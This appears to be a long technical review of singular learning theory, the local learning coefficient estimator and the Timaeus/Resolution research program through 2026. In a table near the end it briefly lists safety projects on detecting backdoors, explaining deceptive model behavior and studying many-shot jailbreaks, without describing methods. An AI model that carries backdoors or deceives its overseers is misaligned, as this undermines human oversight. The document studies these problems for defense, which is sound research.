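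Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the definition requires a minimum, but say that the estimator's formula applies to any weights and that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull was strong enough. The calculation supports their claim about stability. But away from a minimum, the meaning of the estimate still depends on γ and nβ, because there is no theoretical LLC for it to approach.

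Plateaus are the safest places to measure because the gradient is small there. But a network can also slow down near a saddle point, where some directions curve downward. At these settings, a direction with curvature −1 contributes −0.14 to the estimate, and the pull can't hold the sampler if the curvature is below −4.6.

Furman and Lau avoided the problem in deep linear networks by replacing the training targets with the checkpoint's own outputs. For a language model, one could similarly measure how far its predictions diverge from the checkpoint's. The model can then reproduce the "true" distribution exactly, so the finite-variance condition also holds. But the estimate then measures a different quantity, which is how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the current function, including its mistakes.

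The theory assumes independent examples, but a transformer's loss averages over many overlapping parts of the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues tested whether this matters in the regression network by sampling contexts of random length, which gives a proper likelihood. The order of the checkpoints stayed the same, and the estimates hardly changed except at the final checkpoint.

### Measurements far from the limit

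The settings that protect the estimate against slopes also move it further from the limit in which the theory defines the LLC. At the language model's settings, a quadratic direction with a curvature of 4.6 contributes only half its true value, and quadratic directions with less curvature contribute a smaller fraction.

That threshold assumes γ = 100, but Hoogland and colleagues aren't consistent about γ. Their text gives 100 for this model, while their table of settings lists 200, which would raise the threshold to 9.2. The sampling rule printed in the appendix uses γ/2 where the usual rule has γ, so both numbers may describe the same sampler. The difference matters for anyone reproducing the curve:

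| Curvature | Contribution at γ = 100 | Contribution at γ = 200 | True LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.478 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.260 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.049 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Over the whole run, the estimate rose by 57.7. At γ = 100, either about 115 new, very steep directions or about 650 new directions with curvature 1 would produce this rise. The true LLC would rise by 57.7 in the first case, by about 325 in the second, and not at all if existing directions had only become steeper.

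Watanabe's theorem allows such a low nβ, since β can be any constant multiple of 1/log n. For the language model, with a million sequences set aside for sampling, the multiple is 0.0003. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows with the multiple fixed. At a single n, any temperature can be written in this form, so the theorem gives no bound on the error.

Hoogland and colleagues chose the low value for practical reasons. They generally advise making β as large as possible, up to 1/log n, and γ as small as possible without letting the chain escape.

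One could also argue that a network trained on finite data should be measured at a finite tolerance. Lau and colleagues mention such a quantity, the learning capacity, which other researchers proposed as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient. It levels off at very small and very large n and changes sharply in between. This makes it reasonable to measure, but also makes a value at one tolerance a poor guide to the limit. Repeating a developmental curve at several values of nβ and γ would show which of its features depend on the tolerance.

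### A Gaussian in place of a ball

The estimator replaces the theory's small ball around a parameter with a Gaussian pull of strength γ toward that parameter. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that, under certain conditions on γ, the coefficient of log n is still the LLC.

The toy loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ shows why some condition is necessary. Put the checkpoint at (1, 0), where the LLC is 1/2. The origin is just as good and has an LLC of 1/4. It lies at distance 1, so the pull adds ½γ to its free energy. Ignoring constants, the origin takes over once

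¼ log n > ½γ

The region near the origin starts to outweigh the region near the checkpoint at about 8 examples when γ = 1, and at about 500 million when γ = 10. For any fixed γ this eventually happens, so the coefficient in the limit is 1/4 rather than the checkpoint's 1/2. If γ grows like (log n)², the pull toward the checkpoint is strong enough to make the origin's contribution negligible, but still weak compared with the loss near the checkpoint.

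Even that isn't enough if a distant point has a lower loss than the checkpoint, because that point's advantage grows in proportion to n. Excluding it would require γ to grow just as fast, and then shallow directions would never count fully.

In practice, the chains stay local mainly because they are short. A sampler that starts at the checkpoint and takes a few thousand small steps won't reach a distant minimum, even if most of the target distribution's weight is there. This makes the estimates more reasonable than you would expect from the formula alone. It also means that the number of steps partly defines what is measured, so a perfect sampler could give a worse estimate of the LLC than an imperfect one.

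### Why the convergence theorems don't apply

Most proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. This assumption is false for linear networks with more than one layer.

A network with one weight per layer shows why. If all N weights equal s and the target is 1, the loss is (sᴺ − 1)². With one layer, the gradient is linear in s. With two layers, it grows like s³, so doubling a large s multiplies the gradient by about 8, and with five layers by about 512. No constant α can bound this growth.

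Some proofs use a more flexible growth condition, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate its standard version too.

In the two-layer example, as with the loss w⁴, a sampler would diverge only far from where it starts. With the step size and nβ that Lau and colleagues used for their smallest networks, it becomes unstable when both weights exceed about 21, while the pull toward the starting point limits a weight's spread to about 1. This is consistent with the good accuracy in deep linear networks, but the calculation covers only one toy network, and no one has yet proved when a short local run gives the right answer.

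Researchers have proposed modified samplers that avoid the divergence, and Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark of five samplers includes none of them. The modified samplers would restore a guarantee about very long runs, but LLC estimation needs one about short runs.

### From a whole model to one dead unit

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) compared the sampler with a method that doesn't use sampling. A dead direction is a direction in weight space along which the Fisher information vanishes at the checkpoint. One forms, for example, when all the weights into and out of a hidden unit shrink to zero. At a distance t along the direction, the Fisher information grows like t^(2(k−1)), so its slope on a log-log plot gives the order k. The loss rises like t^(2k), and the direction's own learning coefficient is 1/(2k).

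The method recovered the expected order in networks with a planted or predictable dead direction. A dead unit has order 2 with the GELU activation and order 3 with squared ReLU. In trained linear networks of depth 3, 4 and 5, the method estimated orders of 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. It therefore tests a kind of degeneracy beyond the curved surfaces of constant loss in the deep linear benchmark.

Shirodkar then ran both methods on transformers trained on modular arithmetic:

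| What varies | Result | Did the chains agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, calibrated settings | LLC estimate 116.7 ± 2.2 | yes |
| Whole GELU model, settings from another network | LLC estimate 157 ± 57 | no |
| One feedforward block | LLC estimate 147 ± 2 | yes |
| One dead unit | negative LLC estimate | no setting passed |
| One dead direction, without sampling | k = 3, so 1/6 | no chains needed |

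The estimate of 157 ± 57 mostly shows the danger of reusing settings. The calibrated estimates are much more precise, but the block's estimate is higher than the whole model's. With a quadratic loss and fixed settings, freezing weights can only lower the estimate. In general, though, freezing weights can raise the LLC. For example, the loss (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − w₄)² has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin, which rises to 3/4 if w₄ is frozen. More likely, the block's estimate is higher because the two measurements explore different regions, or because the checkpoint isn't an exact minimum and the whole-model sampler reaches lower loss.

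The negative estimate for the dead unit shows that the sampler can't resolve one degenerate direction, but it doesn't show that the sampler fails on sums over many directions. The direction's true coefficient is only 1/6, far smaller than the uncertainty of the whole-model estimate, so even a small error in the baseline would be enough to make the estimate negative.

Calibration was also a problem across checkpoints. Shirodkar compared 18 checkpoints from several optimizers and found no single configuration that gave positive, converged estimates for all of them. Even after separate tuning, Shirodkar had to drop seven. A developmental curve needs the same settings throughout, so the curves researchers can measure this way may come from runs that are unusually easy to calibrate.

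Comparing optimizers gives the best clue to what the estimate responds to. In one-block transformers that learned addition modulo 113, the dead directions had order 3 under both SGD and AdamW, but the estimated LLC of the feedforward block was 756 for SGD and 23 for AdamW. Shirodkar attributes the gap to the rest of the block, which weight decay had compressed in the AdamW run but not in the SGD run. So the block estimate and the order of one direction measure different things, and we can infer little about two networks' total LLCs from a match between their orders.

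Shirodkar also computed an effective dimension, ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + 0.1), where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of an approximate Fisher matrix. The LLC estimator would follow the same formula on a quadratic loss with γ/(nβ) = 0.1. Across seven optimizers, the rank correlation between this effective dimension and the estimated LLC was 0.82 for feedforward blocks and 0.79 for attention blocks. The matrix's rank, which ignores how steep each direction is, had a correlation of only 0.29.

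This suggests that much of the variation in the estimates comes from ordinary curvature, weighted by a tolerance. The match doesn't settle the question, because it covers only seven optimizers, the effective dimension for SGD was 65 rather than 756, and the two measures disagreed about which of two AdamW settings gave the more complex feedforward block. The method without sampling can't replace the LLC estimate, because it requires first identifying the dead directions, and there is no general way to combine their orders into a total for a large network.

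### Does SGD behave like a posterior?

Even with an exact estimator, the theory would still describe the Bayesian posterior rather than SGD. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues, suggested extending the theory from ideal Bayesian inference to an algorithm that can run in practice, such as a sampler that converges to the posterior. Perhaps some geometric quantity controls how long the sampler takes, just as the learning coefficient controls how much data is needed.

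Lau and colleagues suspect that the LLC also describes the biases of SGD, but write that researchers have established its role rigorously only for Bayesian learning. *Almost Bayesian*, for example, tries to connect SGD to Bayesian learning with a porous-space model of SGD.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, takes a more rigorous approach to a narrower question. Once a network has reached zero training loss, where does noise carry it? The model of training is

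dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the training loss, B is random noise of equal strength in all directions, and 1/β plays the role of the learning rate. As β grows, the process can move only along the set where V is zero. Larsson divides this set into strata, each containing the points with a particular LLC and multiplicity.

The zero set of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ consists of the two axes. If the process starts on the axis w₁ = 0, where the LLC is 1/2, noise keeps pushing w₁ slightly off zero. The loss then also slopes in the w₂ direction, which pushes w₂ toward the origin. The average drift is −2/w₂, which strengthens without limit near the origin. The process reaches the origin and moves onto the other axis, where the LLC is 1/4. The drift toward the origin there is only −1/(2w₁), and the process never returns to the first axis.

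Larsson's results suggest that the same thing happens in general, with the process moving within one stratum until it hits a more singular one, then continuing there. Li and colleagues had earlier shown that SGD drifts toward flatter minima, but they assumed that the best weights form a smooth surface and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction leading away from it. Larsson's argument allows crossings and higher-order flatness, the cases SLT was built for.

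Such a drift could help explain the stages in which the estimated LLC falls, because a network that has stopped improving might still move toward more degenerate weights. The timing is at least conceivable, since the regression transformer trained for half a million steps, and one unit of time in the limiting process corresponds to about a million steps with gradient noise of unit size and a learning rate of 0.001.

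The assumptions rule out a direct application, however:

- The loss must be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The noise must be equally strong in all directions, while the noise in SGD depends on the data and on the current weights.
- The process must start on the zero set (or on a connected set of local minima), and language models don't reach zero loss.
- The result concerns the training loss on a fixed dataset as the learning rate shrinks, while Watanabe's theorems concern the population loss as the dataset grows.

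Larsson also doesn't prove that the process converges to the proposed limit. The theorem shows that certain energy functionals, which characterize the process, converge on each stratum separately. Joining the motion on different strata into a single process is still heuristic.

The same drift should affect the LLC sampler, since SGLD follows nearly the same equation with an added pull toward the starting point. A long chain with a weak pull would tend to move from a less degenerate starting point to a more degenerate one nearby, and the estimate would then reflect the second point's lower LLC. This is another reason the number of steps matters.

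Shirodkar's experiments show that results can depend heavily on the optimizer. A student network with 64 hidden units learned to imitate a teacher with 4, so most of its units were unnecessary. When the targets were exact, a dead direction of order 3 appeared under SGD, AdamW and two other optimizers. When noise was added to the targets, SGD still produced a clean dead unit at every noise level, but under AdamW the spare units fitted the noise and none died.

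The posterior depends on the model, the data and the prior, but not on the optimizer. Comparing SGD with AdamW is imperfect because they apply weight decay differently, which acts somewhat like a different prior. Still, evidence that SGD tends to find degenerate solutions may not carry over to AdamW and its relatives, the standard optimizers for training transformers.

### Would a low LLC mean a simple function?

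In the 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse objects that a bias toward a low LLC doesn't explain why networks learn simple functions, and better estimates wouldn't answer this objection. As Lau and colleagues present it, the explanation would be circular because the LLC measures which parameters the model is biased toward. One would still have to explain why those parameters compute simple functions.

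Lau and colleagues contrast the LLC with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which doesn't depend on the model. The two disagree in their example that blends a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Near w = 0, the output differs from f₂ by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error grows like w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. Near w = 1, the factor 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so the squared error is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2.

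If f₁ and f₂ have a mean squared difference of 1, 56% of the interval reproduces the lookup table with an error below 0.0001, while only 0.13% reproduces the simple function that accurately. Swapping f₁ and f₂ in the formula would reverse these percentages without changing which functions the model can compute. Replacing w⁸ by w would make both LLCs 1/2. The LLC's invariance under a change of coordinates doesn't apply here, because w⁸ has no smooth inverse at zero.

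Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived because the weights of a real network define the algorithm it runs, much like source code, rather than just blending two ready-made functions. They leave to future work the question of whether this links a low LLC to a short program.

Kosoy saw essentially the same gap and suggested looking for a relationship between neural networks' learning coefficients and other, independently justified measures of simplicity. Without such a relationship, an accurate LLC would show that one solution takes up more volume than another in a given network, but not that it is a simpler or safer way to solve the task.

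### Three claims about the estimates

The disputes bear differently on three claims: that the number is the LLC, that it orders networks by degeneracy, and that it is a useful detector of change. Each supports a different use:

| Claim | Use that depends on it |
|---|---|
| The number is close to the theoretical LLC | putting it into the free energy formula to calculate when one solution should replace another |
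| It puts networks in the right order of degeneracy | saying that one solution is more degenerate than another |
| It responds reliably to changes in the network | locating stage boundaries and choosing which components to inspect |

The first claim has good support in deep linear networks, where the exact values are known, but almost none for transformers midway through training. For these transformers, the LLC may not be defined, and the tolerance is so wide that most shallow directions contribute little to the estimate. The estimates from the two-layer language model should not go into the free energy formula.

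Support for the second claim is mixed. The better samplers usually rank deep linear networks correctly, and the estimates ranked the phases of the toy model sensibly. But the estimate also rises when the loss becomes steeper, or when the weights shrink while the function stays the same. An ordering that holds over a wide range of γ and nβ is much better evidence of a difference in degeneracy than one measured at a single setting.

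The third claim does not depend on the other two. A detector can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it measures, as long as it finds the same boundaries when the experiment is repeated and those boundaries match changes identified independently. By that standard, the evidence from small transformers is encouraging. But if only this claim holds, SLT provides no special reason to prefer the LLC over the Hessian trace, the effective dimension or task-specific scores. The choice among them would then depend on how much each reveals for the compute it takes.

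## How the program changed between 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, Hoogland and colleagues gave themselves six months to find out whether transitions were a sound basis for interpreting networks. They turned the plan into a list of checks in their grant proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Hoogland later reviewed the list in a Manifund update.

| Planned check | State in early 2024 |
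|---|---|
| Finish analyzing the toy model of superposition | done |
| Do a similar analysis for induction heads | counted as done, through the study of two small transformers |
| Detect transitions in varied networks with known circuits | partly done, in deep linear networks and small transformers but no vision network |
| Sort the weights at each transition into state and control variables | not done |
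| Examine networks at the transitions and compare them with the finished circuits | partly done |
| Assess in confidence whether the work could speed up AI capabilities | not mentioned in the update |

The checks took about seven months. In the progress report *Timaeus's First Four Months* (February 2024), Timaeus declared the agenda's basic premises validated. Two of the four papers supporting this conclusion were already mostly or entirely finished when Timaeus launched in October 2023.

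The induction head check was also a weaker test than the word "similar" suggests, because nobody can calculate a transformer's phases the way researchers calculated the toy model's. Timaeus wrote that changes in the LLC "predict" transitions in these networks, but the researchers had matched the changes to the transitions after training.

Timaeus also began calling the changes in transformers developmental stages instead of phase transitions, because they aren't necessarily fast when measured in training steps. This weakens John Wentworth's argument that transitions matter most for safety because observers can't extrapolate through them, since a stage that lasts tens of thousands of steps may leave plenty of time to notice where the network is heading.

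### Tools from the second phase

The agenda set no deadline for the second phase, and when Hoogland and colleagues wrote it, they didn't know what that phase's tools would look like. The first tool, the refined LLC, came out more than a year later, in 2024. Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions followed in 2025, and patterning in 2026. Each gives more detail than a single LLC for the whole network, so this part of the plan worked out much as Hoogland and colleagues had hoped.

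The plan to sort weights into state and control variables produced no results in the next year. Susceptibilities are perhaps the closest substitute, but they involve varying the data and measuring how components respond, instead of classifying the weights.

Scaling went faster than planned. In February 2024, the goal was to analyze GPT-2 by the end of the year. *Timaeus in 2024* (February 2025) reported that Timaeus had run its techniques on models with billions of parameters. Timaeus credited parallel computing, step sizes borrowed from adaptive optimizers, and the finding that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements even in large models. It said this eliminated its main concerns about tractability. But these measurements can't be checked against exact values in large transformers, and Ji and colleagues later had trouble with the sampler at standard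 settings on Pythia-1B.

Finding circuits automatically has taken longer. Timaeus expected to know by mid-2024 whether it was feasible, and a year later was still expecting new techniques for it in 2025. The most ambitious hope for that year was to read control flow, recursion and error correction directly from the geometry of the loss. Susceptibilities have so far recovered groups of heads and clusters of tokens, which is far short of that goal.

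### From detecting transitions to shaping what data teaches

By late 2024, Hoogland was describing developmental interpretability as one part of a larger agenda. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland distinguished two questions about the loss landscape. The first is how the geometry around a network changes during training. The second, which doesn't require a training history, is how the geometry around a single checkpoint changes when the data change. That change might show whether the network will compute its answers differently on unfamiliar inputs.

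The 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*, by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, put both questions into one framework. It links four kinds of structure, which Timaeus calls the S4 correspondence:

1. The training data and the architecture determine the loss landscape.
2. The landscape and the optimizer determine the course of training.
3. Training selects the algorithms inside the network.
4. Those algorithms determine how the network behaves on new inputs.

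Transitions belong to the second and third steps, so detecting them became a way to trace how data produce behavior. Wang and Murfet's parentheses experiment shows why the whole chain matters, since changing the data shifted which of two equally accurate rules new networks learned.

Timaeus gave a practical reason for the change. Developers align language models mainly by choosing training data, including the human ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can see the resulting behavior, but not how the data produced it. Timaeus hoped that a theory of the steps between data and behavior would let developers choose data more reliably. It called choosing data this way "writing", as opposed to the "reading" of interpretability.

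The new aim is closer to what Vanessa Kosoy recommended when she reviewed the agenda, since it prioritizes generalization over transitions. It is also harder to test. Researchers can check whether a stage boundary recurs in another training run, but a claim about the whole chain can fail at any link, and the S4 correspondence doesn't specify how strong each link has to be.

### What happened to the safety projects

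Timaeus first tried to apply its tools to immediate safety problems in 2024. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it asked donors for $670,000 to carry out four new projects and finish some others. It received $80,680. Hoogland reported on the four in August 2026:

| Proposed project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An evaluation based on understanding a model, not only testing its behavior | became a study of whether models memorize benchmarks; never published, though some ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* |
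| Detecting backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger) with data-refined LLCs | not built; another researcher succeeded with Bayesian influence functions |
| Explaining deceptive behavior through a bias toward simple solutions | the concepts went into the position paper, and applied work continues in patterning |
| Studying jailbreaks that fill a prompt with many examples | not done; the team studied related questions instead |

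Hoogland attributed the changes to the funding shortfall and to priorities that shifted during the research. The first project, which Timaeus called singular psychometrics, had support from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It was meant to use the LLC to distinguish models that had memorized a benchmark from models that could solve new problems of the same kind. Timaeus expected to finish by spring 2025, but other researchers independently took up some of the project's main ideas, which made publishing less worthwhile.

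In early 2025, Timaeus also hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. None of the four outcomes demonstrates such an improvement. The backdoor result is still encouraging because someone outside the project found a use for one of the program's tools.

### Dividing the work between theory and experiment

The program needed people who could prove theorems about singularities and people who could train networks, and few could do both. Hoogland told Filan that Murfet and his students in Melbourne concentrated on theory, while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to apply the methods to large models. The two groups still wrote many papers together.

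Murfet had founded metauni, an online learning community that has hosted hundreds of seminars, and worked out the first plan for applying SLT to alignment through it. The 2023 summit then drew about 140 participants online and 40 in person, and its organizers recorded the lectures so that newcomers could learn the mathematics later. A four-day workshop in Amsterdam and a weekend hackathon followed within months. Next came a week-long conference in Oxford, followed by a separate two-day program that introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems.

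Timaeus also published a Python package, `devinterp`, with introductory notebooks, so experimenters could estimate an LLC without writing their own sampler. Mathematicians and programmers could start with lists of open problems and readings.

Hoogland and colleagues divided the work into separate conference and journal papers, so PhD students and independent researchers could contribute one piece at a time. Chen and colleagues could analyze the toy model while Lau and colleagues developed the estimator, and outside researchers could criticize each paper's claims. Small papers suit a program in which one part can fail without the others, but they make estimates hard to compare across papers because each group tuned its sampler for its own network.

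In early 2024, Timaeus said its bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. It also wanted more compute, and it was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety, which it expected would eventually make it lose good researchers. At the time it had six people and enough money to last until October.

The sampler also took up staff time. Timaeus wrote in its 2024 proposal that every increase in model size required researchers to work out new settings and sanity checks. Only $55,000 of the $670,000 budget was for compute. Computing susceptibilities on Pythia-1.4B later cost $5,000 per checkpoint. At that rate, the compute budget would have paid for 11 checkpoints, too few for a detailed developmental curve.

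Funding became less scarce in 2025, when Timaeus had about $2.5 million and planned to expand its team of eight to as many as twelve.

### Sequent, then Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they discovered that a new formal verification startup had the same name, so they renamed the nonprofit Resolution. The name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the technique that makes Watanabe's free energy theorem possible. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution.

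Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. The other founders include Hoogland and Murfet, who had left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution announced at launch that it planned to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years.

SLT is one of several approaches there. Others include game theory, the study of the personas that language models adopt, and scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. In one oversight method, debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. The founders write that SLT might identify the "knobs" of training, meaning when and where to intervene, but not how to set them. Scalable oversight would help decide which behavior to aim for. Learning theory, in turn, might show whether training can reach the safe equilibrium that a method such as debate is designed to have.

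This is a more modest role than SLT had in 2023, when researchers hoped to read a network's program from its history of transitions. Even this role requires recognizing an important change before it is complete, so that researchers know when to intervene, and so far they have mostly identified such changes afterwards.

The founders wanted a large organization because they think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have very few chances to do so before then. A larger organization can also share the cost of the security that AI companies may require before giving outsiders access to their best models. The founders chose to stay independent of those companies partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment.

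The other reason for scaling up was automated research, which requires engineers and a lot of computing. The founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and recent mathematical results by AI systems. They argue that combining theory with experiments makes automation safer, because a false result has to pass both a proof and an experimental test.

For SLT, this argument is stronger in deep linear networks, where an automated researcher could check an estimate against an exact formula, than in transformers, where there is no exact value to check against. An AI system could produce thousands of smooth LLC curves for a transformer that all share one sampling error, though interventions on the network would still catch some false interpretations. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and they expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch where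 the research depends on judgment.

In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The total is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025, but it has to support all of Resolution's research areas, and Resolution didn't say in the announcement how much will go to SLT.

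A group working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, later joined Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the group said it expected Resolution to avoid automation research that could make AI more capable in general, but didn't want joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything done there. The founders also acknowledge that hiring experienced researchers may worsen the shortage that had held Timaeus back.

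### How outsiders have judged the program

Kosoy praised the agenda for trying to understand deep learning "head on" and for balancing theory with experiment. She thought SLT would become the theory of deep learning if researchers filled the two gaps she had pointed out, which concern SGD and the special properties of neural networks and are still open.

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organization FAR.AI, recommended a grant to Timaeus in 2024. Gleave was impressed by how quickly it had built a team and produced research, and gave it some credit for popularizing the study of networks throughout training. But Gleave was skeptical of elegant theories of deep learning because others, such as the neural tangent kernel (which approximates very wide networks by simpler linear models), had explained less than hoped. Gleave disclosed being an informal adviser to Timaeus and had not evaluated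 the research in depth, so the praise is better evidence about how the organization worked than about whether SLT is right.

UK AISI named the LLC in its research funding agenda as a quantity that might help map the phases of training. That shows interest from a serious funder, but the endorsement isn't fully independent, because AISI's alignment team later helped found Resolution. The field remains small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a catalog of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on it full-time.

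The most detailed outside assessment is the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. It credits the LLC with revealing developmental changes and distinguishing models that have the same training loss, and refined LLCs with separating types of attention heads without anyone specifying the types in advance. However, it rates the scalability of developmental interpretability as low, its robustness to deceptive models as unknown, and any practical impact as long-term. Developmental interpretability also needs checkpoints from training, which outside researchers often can't get.

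The survey reports that researchers have demonstrated refined LLCs only on toy models. Ji and colleagues estimated them in Pythia-1B, so this understates the scale reached, but their trouble with the sampler supports the low rating. The criticism that the evidence is retrospective also applies widely. According to the survey, nearly all evidence that internal changes can give early warning of new behavior comes from analyzing finished training runs.

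Simpler methods are ahead of patterning in the newer aim of shaping models through their data. In work described in the survey, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and they resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it. The largest model used for patterning has 3 million parameters. However, filtering requires developers to know which data to remove, so patterning could be more useful when the connection between the data and an unwanted behavior isn't obvious.
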